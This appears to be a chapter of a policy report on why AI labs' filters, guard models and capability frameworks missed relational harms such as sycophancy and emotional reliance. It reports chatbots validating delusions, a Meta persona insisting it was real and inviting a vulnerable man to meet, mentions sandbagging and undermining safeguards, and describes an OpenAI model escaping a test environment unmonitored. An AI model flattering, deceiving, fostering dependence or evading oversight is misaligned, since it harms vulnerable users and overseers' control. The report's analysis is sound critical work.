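The safeguards could also fail in long conversations on subjects they did cover. OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 not to provide self-harm instructions. But its *Helping people when they need it most*, published on August 26, 2025, acknowledges that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. The post also says that OpenAI's classifiers sometimes failed to block content because they underestimated its severity. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI the same month.

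In the same post, OpenAI also said that its first protections had prioritized acute self-harm and that other kinds of distress could go unrecognized. It gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might take this as play and subtly reinforce it by asking curious questions. In another post, *Optimizing ChatGPT*, the company said that GPT-4o had in rare instances fallen short in "recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". OpenAI began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions.

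OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that the model can use in a later conversation. In OpenAI's tests of long conversations that grew riskier over time, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. This shows that a lab can move beyond judging one message at a time, but OpenAI built the system only for those two kinds of danger. It named biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions and did not mention dependence or delusion.

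### What OpenAI's investigators looked for

OpenAI also had an investigations team that could in principle have noticed what the filter missed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 the team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. One of its first warnings came in March, when chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

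The team targeted only people using ChatGPT to hurt someone else. OpenAI had already reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, and it had responded with new tests and classifiers. But a person who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day is not misusing it, so even a very good search for misuse would miss them.

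Searching for distress has drawbacks too, because it means looking through people's most private conversations. In August 2025, OpenAI said that human reviewers examined cases in which users planned to harm others, and that the reviewers might alert the police. It said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. Privacy explains why OpenAI would hesitate to act on individual cases, but it is a weaker reason for not counting them, since a company can estimate how common a problem is from a sample of conversations without identifying anyone. By November 2025, the company was searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

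### Meta's list of permitted sentences

OpenAI mostly wrote lists of what was forbidden. Meta also gave its staff examples of what a chatbot could acceptably say, including in romantic role-play. The examples were in "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that Reuters obtained in August 2025. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. Staff and contractors used it to decide which behavior to treat as acceptable when they built and trained Meta's chatbots.

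Many entries in the standards drew very fine lines. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* recounts that if a user asked for a picture of a topless Taylor Swift, the chatbot could respond with one of her holding an enormous fish. Far more seriously, the standards permitted chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", while forbidding them to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta had evidently thought about which words crossed a line, but it had accepted that a chatbot could behave romantically toward a child.

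The document also placed no restrictions on chatbots claiming to be real people or suggesting meetings, according to *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025). Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey whose mind had not fully recovered from a stroke, chatted with a Meta persona called "Big sis Billie" on Facebook Messenger. He never asked for romantic role-play, but the chatbot confessed feelings for him, assured him repeatedly that it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died three days later, in March 2025. A notice at the top of the chat said that the messages were AI-generated, but the chatbot's first few texts had pushed it off the screen.

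The exchange was only about a thousand words long, and a rule for single messages could have caught its most dangerous lines. DeepMind had trained Sparrow in 2022 not to pretend to have a body or a human life, so Meta's problem was partly its choice of rules. Current and former employees told Horwitz that the policies reflected the company's emphasis on engagement. Two of them said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on that.

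Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples involving children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that the company had removed them. He said Meta's policies prohibited content that sexualizes children, but acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. According to the document, its standards did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable answers. Meta declined to comment on Wongbandue's death. It kept the rules allowing romantic role-play with adults.

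Meta later tightened the rules for teenagers, as The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025) reports. Robert Mahari of Stanford University had warned in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) that age limits would leave many people without protection, since Wongbandue was an adult and anyone experiencing loneliness may be vulnerable.

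### Current filters and companion chatbots

Filters have improved a great deal since 2022, and some now read a whole conversation before judging the latest reply. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li et al., 2026) tested whether such filters, called guard models, can detect relational harms, using 13 categories of harmful companion behavior. Nine are mostly familiar, such as hate speech and self-harm. The other four are disregard for the user's feelings, control, manipulation and infidelity, which here means that a romantic companion expresses love for someone else.

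The team first tested ten chatbot models. It created 1,300 situations, each with an invented user, a companion character and a scenario. One AI model played the user and pushed the companion toward a particular harm. The chatbot being tested played the companion and was given only its character and the conversation so far. A third model judged the results, and its judgments closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of 390 conversations. The team ran every situation at lengths of one, three, five and seven turns.

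On average, 9.80% of one-turn conversations contained the harmful behavior, compared with 28.14% of seven-turn conversations. Seven replies give a chatbot seven chances to fail, so the increase doesn't prove that the chatbots got worse as they went along. If each reply carried an independent 9.80% risk, about 51% of the seven-turn conversations would contain a failure. Still, a one-turn test would have missed the harmful behavior in 83.58% of the seven-turn conversations that contained it, because the first reply was fine.

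A model that handled forbidden content well could still do poorly on relationships. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest overall failure rate of the ten models, at 3.80%, but failed in 27% of the infidelity scenarios. Across the five safest models, the failure rate was 9.54% for the four relational categories together and 6.37% for the other nine categories, though one could reasonably doubt that a chatbot's infidelity belongs on the same list as suicide.

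The guard models did much worse. Liao and colleagues gave each one the 13 categories as its policy and graded it with F1, a score out of 100 that rewards catching harmful replies and penalizes false alarms. Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard scored zero on all four relational categories. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 22.86 on control, 11.54 on infidelity and zero on the other two. These filters had the conversation and a description of the harm, so neither a lack of memory nor a missing category can fully explain the failure.

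Training on examples helped. The team fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on conversations from its own tests, marking the first reply where each one went wrong. The resulting filter averaged 56.17 on the four relational categories, while the three general-purpose models the team used as judges averaged between 44.26 and 48.39. It scored only 24 on disregard, which even people find hard to define. On one set of real companion conversations, it averaged just 19.11 across all categories, barely above the 17.34 of the original Llama Guard 3 with the same policy.

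The failure rates come from a deliberately harsh test, since the team chose the simulated user that provoked the most failures. The longest conversations had seven turns, compared with a hundred in the press-release example. Liao and colleagues built the test for companion chatbots, but none of its 13 categories is flattery or emotional reliance. A chatbot that agreed with everything a lonely person said could still do very well on it, as long as it was never cruel, jealous or controlling.

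## How capability frameworks set the threshold for a safety risk

In 2023 the leading labs began to supplement content filters, which check what a message contains, with capability frameworks. These frameworks deal with what a model could help someone do, and they can hold back a whole release instead of a single reply. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

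A harm that one of these frameworks covers can stop a launch. But the threshold for coverage is very high, because the labs wrote the frameworks for catastrophes such as a biological attack. OpenAI initially tracked one risk close to relational harm, persuasion, but dropped that category in April 2025, the month it released the flattering update to GPT-4o.

### Persuasion in the first Preparedness Framework

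In the beta version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) described its four tracked categories, including persuasion, as the smallest set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. A model could score low, medium, high or critical in each category. A model that still scored above medium in any category with safeguards in place could not be released, and one that still scored critical could not be developed further.

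OpenAI graded persuasion by comparing the model with human persuaders. At the low level, the model's writing is about as convincing as a poor article. At the medium level, it matches an op-ed from a reputable news outlet or a conversation with a typical stranger. At the high level, the model has the effect of a "country-wide change agent", and at the critical level it could get almost anyone to act on "a belief that goes against their natural interest". OpenAI was worried because strong persuasion normally takes a person a lot of effort, and a model could supply it for almost nothing.

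This scale would probably have missed the chatbot used by the man who stopped answering his brother, even though he arguably acted on a belief that went against his interest. OpenAI justified the levels with examples such as scams, biased journalism and election interference, in which someone uses a model to influence other people. The levels also rank how convincing the content is, and his chatbot's replies were not especially convincing. They worked because he came back every night and already half believed them. A model could have the same effect and still be rated medium, the level OpenAI gave GPT-4o.

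The category was still useful, because it gave OpenAI a reason to measure how a model affects people and a rule for withholding the model if the result was bad. In the 2023 version, OpenAI also called its list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", using new research and misuse it observed. But it was looking for unknown kinds of catastrophe, and emotional reliance was a harm to individuals that its staff already knew about.

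### Severe harm and the five criteria

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025. In a footnote, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety work covers many lesser harms.

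The new version tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels, which it said played no part in how it ran the framework. It tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a framework from Meta. Biological weapons are a good example of the risks the criteria were designed for.

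| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Example: biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm | A novice uses the model's help to make a known pathogen |
| Measurable | Tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm | Questions on each stage of making a weapon, from idea to release |
| Severe | A plausible scenario that reaches the severe-harm threshold | An attack kills thousands of people |
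| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 and without frontier AI | Someone with only basic training succeeds |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | The pathogen spreads before anyone can contain it |

OpenAI's management makes the final decision even on tracked risks, so its safety staff have no veto. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, found the structure more sensible than before. But it criticized OpenAI for not stating how sure it must be that a safeguard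 works, and said that without this the framework was not "much of a commitment".

### Emotional reliance measured against the criteria

OpenAI has not published an assessment of emotional reliance against these five criteria, and the one below is this report's own. A risk has to meet all five, so one clear failure excludes it.

Emotional reliance could plausibly cause serious harm to one person. For example, someone might turn to a chatbot every night, let friendships lapse and then have nobody to call in a crisis. Because the same model talks to a very large number of people, this could happen to many of them.

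Whether the total would be severe depends on the rate of harm and on what counts as a grave injury. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and reliance on it leads to death or grave injury for one in 100,000 of them. Those 5,000 people would be enough to meet OpenAI's definition. At one in a million, the total would be 500, which is too few. Both rates are invented, and the evidence on real users is too weak to choose between them. A psychotic episode might qualify as a grave injury, but losing touch with a brother would not. OpenAI's definition sets a number of victims but no period or number of events, so it doesn't clearly rule out adding up separate cases.

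The requirement for measurement is harder to meet because OpenAI asks for tests of capability, and emotional reliance depends more on what a model tends to do and who is using it. A very capable model might cause little reliance if its developers trained it to encourage people to see their friends, while Replika caused plenty in 2020 with a model that is primitive by today's standards. OpenAI later tested for emotional reliance by measuring how well a model's replies follow policy. These tests are part of the Production Benchmarks in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

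Emotional reliance doesn't meet this criterion as written. But version 2 does cover some tendencies. It lists research categories that OpenAI would study without yet tracking, and two of them, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) and undermining safeguards, cover a model's "ability and propensity" to do these things. If OpenAI could study those propensities, it could also have studied a model's propensity to discourage users from logging off.

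Whether emotional reliance is "net new" depends on whether the outcome in question is one attached user or a whole population of them. People were falling in love with Replika before the end of 2021, and manipulative partners isolated their victims long before computers existed. But OpenAI's wording includes scale and cost, and nobody in 2021 could offer hundreds of millions of people a fluent companion at almost no cost. Replika is also an imperfect example of reliance without frontier AI, since it ran on GPT-3, one of the most advanced models of its day.

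Emotional reliance fails most clearly on the last criterion. It grows over weeks or months, during which a company can change the model, suggest breaks or direct the user to help. Suicide is irreversible, but other people may have had a long time to step in before it happened. The best counterargument is that people who rely on a chatbot may not want anyone to change it, as Luka found when it took erotic chat away from Replika's users. Their resistance makes the harm difficult to remedy, but not impossible.

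The criteria therefore justify leaving emotional reliance off the tracked list, but they don't explain its absence from the research categories. OpenAI created those for capabilities that fail the criteria but might still contribute to severe harm. It put nuclear and radiological weapons there, partly because it could not fully study them without access to classified information, and promised to develop threat models and tests for all the capabilities in this group. Emotional reliance would have qualified if OpenAI had thought it could plausibly contribute to harm on the scale of thousands of deaths.

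### Where OpenAI sent persuasion

Persuasion did not become a research category either. OpenAI said in its announcement that it would handle the risk through its Model Spec, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse, such as covert influence operations. In the framework, it argued that many problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions. As examples of its contribution, it cited its role in C2PA, an industry group that works on ways to record where media came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject.

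These measures mainly target people who use AI to manipulate others, especially in politics. A label saying that AI wrote a text doesn't help someone who already knows they are talking to ChatGPT. None of the measures tests a model before release, either. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion before releasing them. OpenAI had moved persuasion out of the part of its framework where a bad score could block a release, and into rules and research, which could not block one.

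The passage on persuasion also briefly mentions relational harm. OpenAI wrote that it continued to study the "persuasive and relational capabilities of models", including in connection with emotional well-being. This sentence is part of OpenAI's explanation of why persuasion no longer belonged in the framework, so it places this research outside the framework too. OpenAI was therefore aware of the subject when it decided what to cover. If its researchers had found that a model made people dependent, nothing in the framework would have required the company to delay the launch.

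### The argument over the decision

OpenAI's reason for a high bar is sensible, since a group that reviews every possible harm has less time for the ones that could kill thousands. An AI safety researcher outside the company also defended the decision, telling Goldman and Kahn anonymously that OpenAI could reasonably deal with malicious persuasion through its terms of service. The researcher said persuasion was difficult to evaluate before release and less clearly harmful than help with a chemical attack. As an example, Goldman and Kahn cite researchers at Cornell and MIT who found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. A test that measured only how much people's beliefs changed could give that chatbot the same score as one that talked people into a conspiracy theory.

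Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings and other research organizations, told Fortune that OpenAI was ignoring context and that persuasion might be "existentially dangerous to individuals such as children". Of the objections Fortune collected, hers is the closest to a concern about relational harm, because it implies that severity shouldn't be measured only by the number of victims. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the decision a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might downgrade risks just as their models approached them. Some members of the European Parliament similarly complained that a draft EU code of practice had made testing for disinformation voluntary.

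In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi criticized the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Thezvi conceded that being able to deal with a harm after it starts is a good reason to leave it out, but argued that a very persuasive model could convince people not to stop it, so they might never undo a harm that was reversible in theory. Thezvi had in mind a model far more persuasive than any that existed in 2025. A weaker version of the argument applies to emotional reliance, because the person who would have to notice the harm may be the one most attached to the chatbot.

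OpenAI's other reason, that its wider safety work covers lesser harms, was much less convincing in April 2025. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested to Fortune that OpenAI might cover persuasion in its existing guidelines on developing and using models. That would be a fair substitute if the guidelines could also delay a launch, but they couldn't do so for flattery or emotional reliance because OpenAI had no release test for either. OpenAI's own reasoning required a lower threshold for these harms elsewhere in its safety program, and it had not yet set one.

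### Why a new personality needed no capability test

OpenAI did not apply the framework to every update. Version 2 covers a new or updated deployment only if it has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. OpenAI lists several examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release
- AI agents that are substantially more capable than earlier ones
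- significant changes in how it deploys a model, such as releasing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), if they make its earlier reports out of date
- incremental updates that turn out to bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability

Under another footnote, if OpenAI fine-tunes a model that it has already found to be below the High threshold, the result ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless staff have reason to believe that its capabilities have increased significantly.

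Suppose OpenAI's staff fine-tune such a model to make it warmer. The new version praises people more and remembers to ask about their day, but it knows no more biology and is no better at hacking. It has no plausible chance of reaching a threshold, so the framework clearly does not apply. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the committee of leaders that reviews test results and decides ambiguous cases, receives no report on it. Even if the group had asked for the full set of tests, the warmer model would have passed, because those tests cover biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement.

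The 2023 version probably wouldn't have caught the update either. In it, OpenAI promised to test as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial capability change", for example whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. A change of tone would not have triggered a test under that rule. Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI by then, still considered version 2 a step backward. He wrote on X that he was glad OpenAI had updated the framework, but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. In the same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

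The way OpenAI runs capability tests also makes them a poor fit for relational harm. Its evaluators try to find the most a determined attacker could get from a model, so they give it the best available tools and use a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request for safety reasons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the aim of bringing out a model's full capabilities among the elements the labs' frameworks share.

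This is the right way to test for weapons risks, since a terrorist will try to get around the model's refusals. To test for emotional reliance, evaluators would instead need to use the product as people actually get it, with its usual persona and memory, and with a user who is not trying to break anything. A capability test deliberately changes the model's ordinary behavior, and that behavior matters most for relational harm.

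### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

The first version of Anthropic's policy had a similar structure. It paired levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

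Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest, took effect on July 8 and includes a roadmap for safety work, regular risk reports and rules for external review of those reports. The policy still concerns catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an unofficial summary of the February version, describes a voluntary framework for such risks. One threshold it gives as an example is knowledge of biology that could help make weapons, which is far from the harm of a chatbot gradually becoming a lonely person's only company.

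Google DeepMind's framework uses Critical Capability Levels. Frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes further measures. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) moved closer to covering flattery, emotional reliance and engagement harms by adding a level for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the new level's definition, which covers models with strong manipulative capabilities that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts".

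Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated April 17, 2026 on the company's page about the policy, still lists harmful manipulation under misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The threshold could apply to a criminal who uses thousands of affectionate chatbots to steal people's savings, but it fits ordinary emotional reliance poorly. If a chatbot makes someone dependent because its training rewarded long conversations, nobody has misused it, except arguably the company that trained it. The change in the user may also be small on any given day and occur outside the contexts Google has identified as high stakes.

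Google DeepMind's research methods are more promising than the definition. Google DeepMind (2026) describes studies in which researchers record people's attitudes on a subject, then randomly assign each person to a comparison group without AI or to an AI with explicit or non-explicit steering. Afterward, they measure attitudes again, observe each person's behavior, and explain the experiment. They study both whether manipulation works (efficacy) and how readily the model attempts it (propensity).

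These studies partly answer the anonymous researcher's point that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. A lab can compare people who talked to the model with people who did not. To study emotional reliance, it would have to run the experiment for weeks and ask participants about their sleep and friendships as well as their opinions. That would be slow, expensive and awkward for a company that updates its chatbot every month or two. Google DeepMind still calls the manipulation level "exploratory".

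### Manipulation returns to OpenAI's rules

OpenAI brought manipulation back into its published rules on May 28, 2026, with the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet requirements in California and the European Union. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the risks covered but says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

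OpenAI's governance framework has a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. The single-incident condition matters for relational harm because if 51 people died after months of separate conversations with the same chatbot, it would be hard to describe their deaths as one incident. A regulator could perhaps argue that the incident was the release of a faulty model, but OpenAI's text does not address this.

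OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. It has risk tiers for cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but none for manipulation. It estimates the probability and severity of harm from the other risks, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It also suggests monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

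Monitoring makes sense for influence operations, which investigators can recognize from how accounts behave together. But OpenAI attributes the lack of tiers to manipulation being a new risk area, which is only partly convincing because the company had defined four levels of persuasion in 2023 and scored GPT-4o against them in 2024.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI had another chance to reconsider the list that summer. One of its unreleased models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI also found early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios noted that most of the Preparedness Framework dated from 2023.

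On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework to combine its safeguards for monitoring, alignment and security. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI understandably concentrated on preventing another escape, and its announcement does not mention persuasion, flattery or emotional reliance.

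That week, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among existing teams (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Those are the three tracked categories from 2025. The spokesperson named no leader for persuasion or relational harm, though Jain's other staff may well have worked on them.

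The rewrite was still unfinished in the fall. OpenAI judged Astra under the existing framework on September 1. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described new guidelines for training runs and said the company was "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from October 7 to November 9. On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains models during research, tests their alignment before wider internal use, and guards against misuse and misalignment after release. Relational harm is not among its main topics.

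OpenAI was still addressing how ChatGPT treats people, but in other documents. The same news page lists an updated Model Spec on October 29 and new protections for teenagers on October 30.

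## Who designed the persona, and what the model specs asked for

While OpenAI's safety staff tested what its models could do, a team called Model Behavior worked on how ChatGPT sounded. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that over the years this team helped change ChatGPT's voice from that of a cautious robot to that of a warm, empathetic friend. When the team's opinion of an update in April 2025 conflicted with the product side's usage figures, the company followed the figures.

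### The vibe check

In spring 2025, engineers preparing an update to ChatGPT made many versions of the model with slightly different training recipes. They kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some users. The Model Behavior team then did what OpenAI called a "vibe check", in effect having experienced staff judge whether the new version's manner seemed right.

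A check like this can catch problems that nobody has thought to measure. But it is also easy to overrule, because a team that reports an odd feeling can't cite a failure rate or show that the model has exceeded an agreed limit.

OpenAI could not always explain how an update had changed the model's manner. In its August 2024 release notes, it said ChatGPT users "tend to prefer" a new version of GPT-4o. It added that it would like to tell people exactly how the answers differed, but was still researching how to measure and describe such changes. OpenAI therefore knew which version users preferred before it could describe the difference. Later notes were more specific, though not always more informative. OpenAI described the model as "a bit more enthusiastic" with emoji in January 2025, and as more "intuitive, creative, and collaborative" in March.

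Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, favored letting people adjust the persona. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quotes her as saying that OpenAI could not make one model whose standards of behavior everyone in the world would love. This is surely true, but it answers complaints about taste better than complaints about harm, because a user who is becoming dependent on a chatbot may well choose the setting that worsens the dependence.

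In September 2025, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI was moving the team, then about 14 people, into its larger Post Training group, and that Jang was leaving it to start a new research group inside the company. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff he wanted the team's work closer to core model development. The move could have given the people who worry about tone more influence over the reward signals that produce it, but did not by itself give them a veto.

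### Return rates and the Code Orange memo

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022 to help develop products that would make money. He had previously worked at Dropbox and Instacart. In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used the chatbot, a decision that Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries was controversial. Researchers were used to judging their work by how impressive it was, and some asked why it mattered whether people used it.

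By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success for OpenAI. The company had also hired rapidly, often from technology companies whose business is keeping people on a screen. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* described a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that presented ChatGPT as a "super assistant" that would compete with human interaction "in the broader game". Companies often make grand claims in such papers, though, and a strategy paper isn't a training target.

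OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company was building ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals, and that it tracked whether people returned because returning showed that the product was useful. That is probably true for most users. But a person who returns every day to fix spreadsheets counts the same in a return rate as one who returns every day because they have stopped calling their friends. To know whether engagement was healthy, OpenAI would also have needed to measure how those users were doing.

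The pressure to raise usage increased after OpenAI made its chatbot safer. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

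A company can reach such a goal in different ways. Suppose 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, on an average of 3.5 days each, which makes 400 million users on a typical day, and OpenAI needs 20 million more. It could attract 40 million new weekly users with the same habits, or persuade existing users to come on about 3.7 days instead of 3.5. (The 800 million is a reported figure from 2025, and the other numbers are invented.) The first way is ordinary growth. The second might be harmless too, but a lab would see the same increase if more of its users were becoming dependent, and that increase would count toward the memo's target.

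That same month, OpenAI also updated GPT-5 to recognize distress better, added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests and wrote new rules on users' relationships. Sam Altman said in mid-October that the company had been able to mitigate the serious mental health problems. Customers also got a choice of personalities, including "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". These changes don't have to conflict with growth, since a chatbot can be pleasant company and still encourage people to go out. But it would be easier to trust that they were compatible if OpenAI had set limits on how it could reach its growth target.

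According to its release notes, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to use fewer teasers that resembled clickbait, such as telling users they would never believe what came next. These annoying phrases are a minor problem compared with dependence, but they give users a reason to send one more message that has little to do with what they came for.

### The Model Spec from 2024 to 2026

The Model Spec is the closest thing to a written brief for ChatGPT's persona. Anyone at OpenAI can comment on it or propose changes, and OpenAI says dozens of people have contributed text. Staff from research, product, safety, policy, legal, communications and other departments take part, and a broad group of them approves the final version. No single team owns the text, so it can't be read as the view of the safety staff or the product staff alone.

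The rules on relational harm arrived over more than two years.

| Version | Sycophancy | Users' relationships | Ungrounded beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | No rule | No rule | State the facts, but don't try to change the user's mind |
| February 2025 | A default against it | A default tone closer to a colleague than a close friend | No rule on delusions |
| October 2025 | Still a default | A fixed rule against undermining human relationships | New guidance on delusions and mania |
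| December 2025 | No major change | Extra principles for users aged 13 to 17 | No major change |
| August 2026 | No major change | Clearer principles for teenagers | Clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises |

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft as a guide for researchers and trainers working on reinforcement learning from human feedback. The draft's six fixed rules covered the chain of command among OpenAI, developers and users, illegal activity, dangerous information, creators' rights, privacy, and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. Most of these are content-filtering concerns. In the full text, OpenAI also barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

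Flattery appeared in that draft only as an example of a bad answer, in which a user asks the model whether it prefers the current president or the former one and it replies that it likes whichever one the user likes. OpenAI used the example to illustrate objectivity, much as researchers at the time treated sycophancy as a problem of accuracy.

Another default might have made things worse for a deluded user. Under the heading "Don't try to change anyone's mind", OpenAI imagined someone who insists that the Earth is flat. The model should first mention the scientific consensus. If the user persists, the ideal reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the model isn't there to persuade them. That is polite and probably wise with a stranger who has an eccentric opinion, but it would mean correcting the woman who thinks her employer's press releases contain messages for her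 only once, then politely dropping the subject. OpenAI seems to have seen the difficulty, because it asked for public comment on this principle in particular and on the model's responsibility not to reinforce misinformation.

### A rule against flattery and a rule against goodbyes

The February 12, 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec was the first with a section called "Don't be sycophantic". OpenAI warned that sycophancy erodes trust and said a model should be useful to people instead of always praising them or taking their side. The facts in an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question. When someone asks for criticism, the model should act as a firm sounding board. In one example, a user shares a haiku, and OpenAI counts warm praise as a violation if the model doesn't mention that the poem breaks the usual syllable pattern.

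OpenAI gave this rule what it calls user-level authority, so a developer or a user can switch it off with an explicit instruction. There are good reasons to allow that. For example, somebody writing a comedy may want a fawning butler. But no rule in the section itself would stop the maker of a companion app from using the same permission to build a chatbot that agrees with lonely people all day.

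In a separate section on honesty, OpenAI allowed "white lies" that make the model a good conversational partner, within the limits set by its rule against sycophancy. In one example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, and the model may not promise that she will. By March 2026, OpenAI described the limit as excluding white lies that could amount to sycophancy and work against the user's interests.

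The same version had a section called "Be engaging" that conflicted with this guidance. OpenAI wanted the model to recognize when someone was just looking for company, and to avoid trying to end a conversation before the user did. If a user said they might watch a movie that night, wishing them fun was a violation because it sounded like a farewell. The approved answer asked whether they had picked one out. The model was supposed to respond to a thank-you by offering more help, and to say goodbye only when the user clearly signed off.

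These are sensible manners in ordinary conversation, and software that ends a conversation early is irritating. But for the man who spends three hours a night in the chat, they amount to telling the model never to suggest stopping. OpenAI made no exception for conversations that had gone on too long, and it began reminding users to take breaks only later in 2025.

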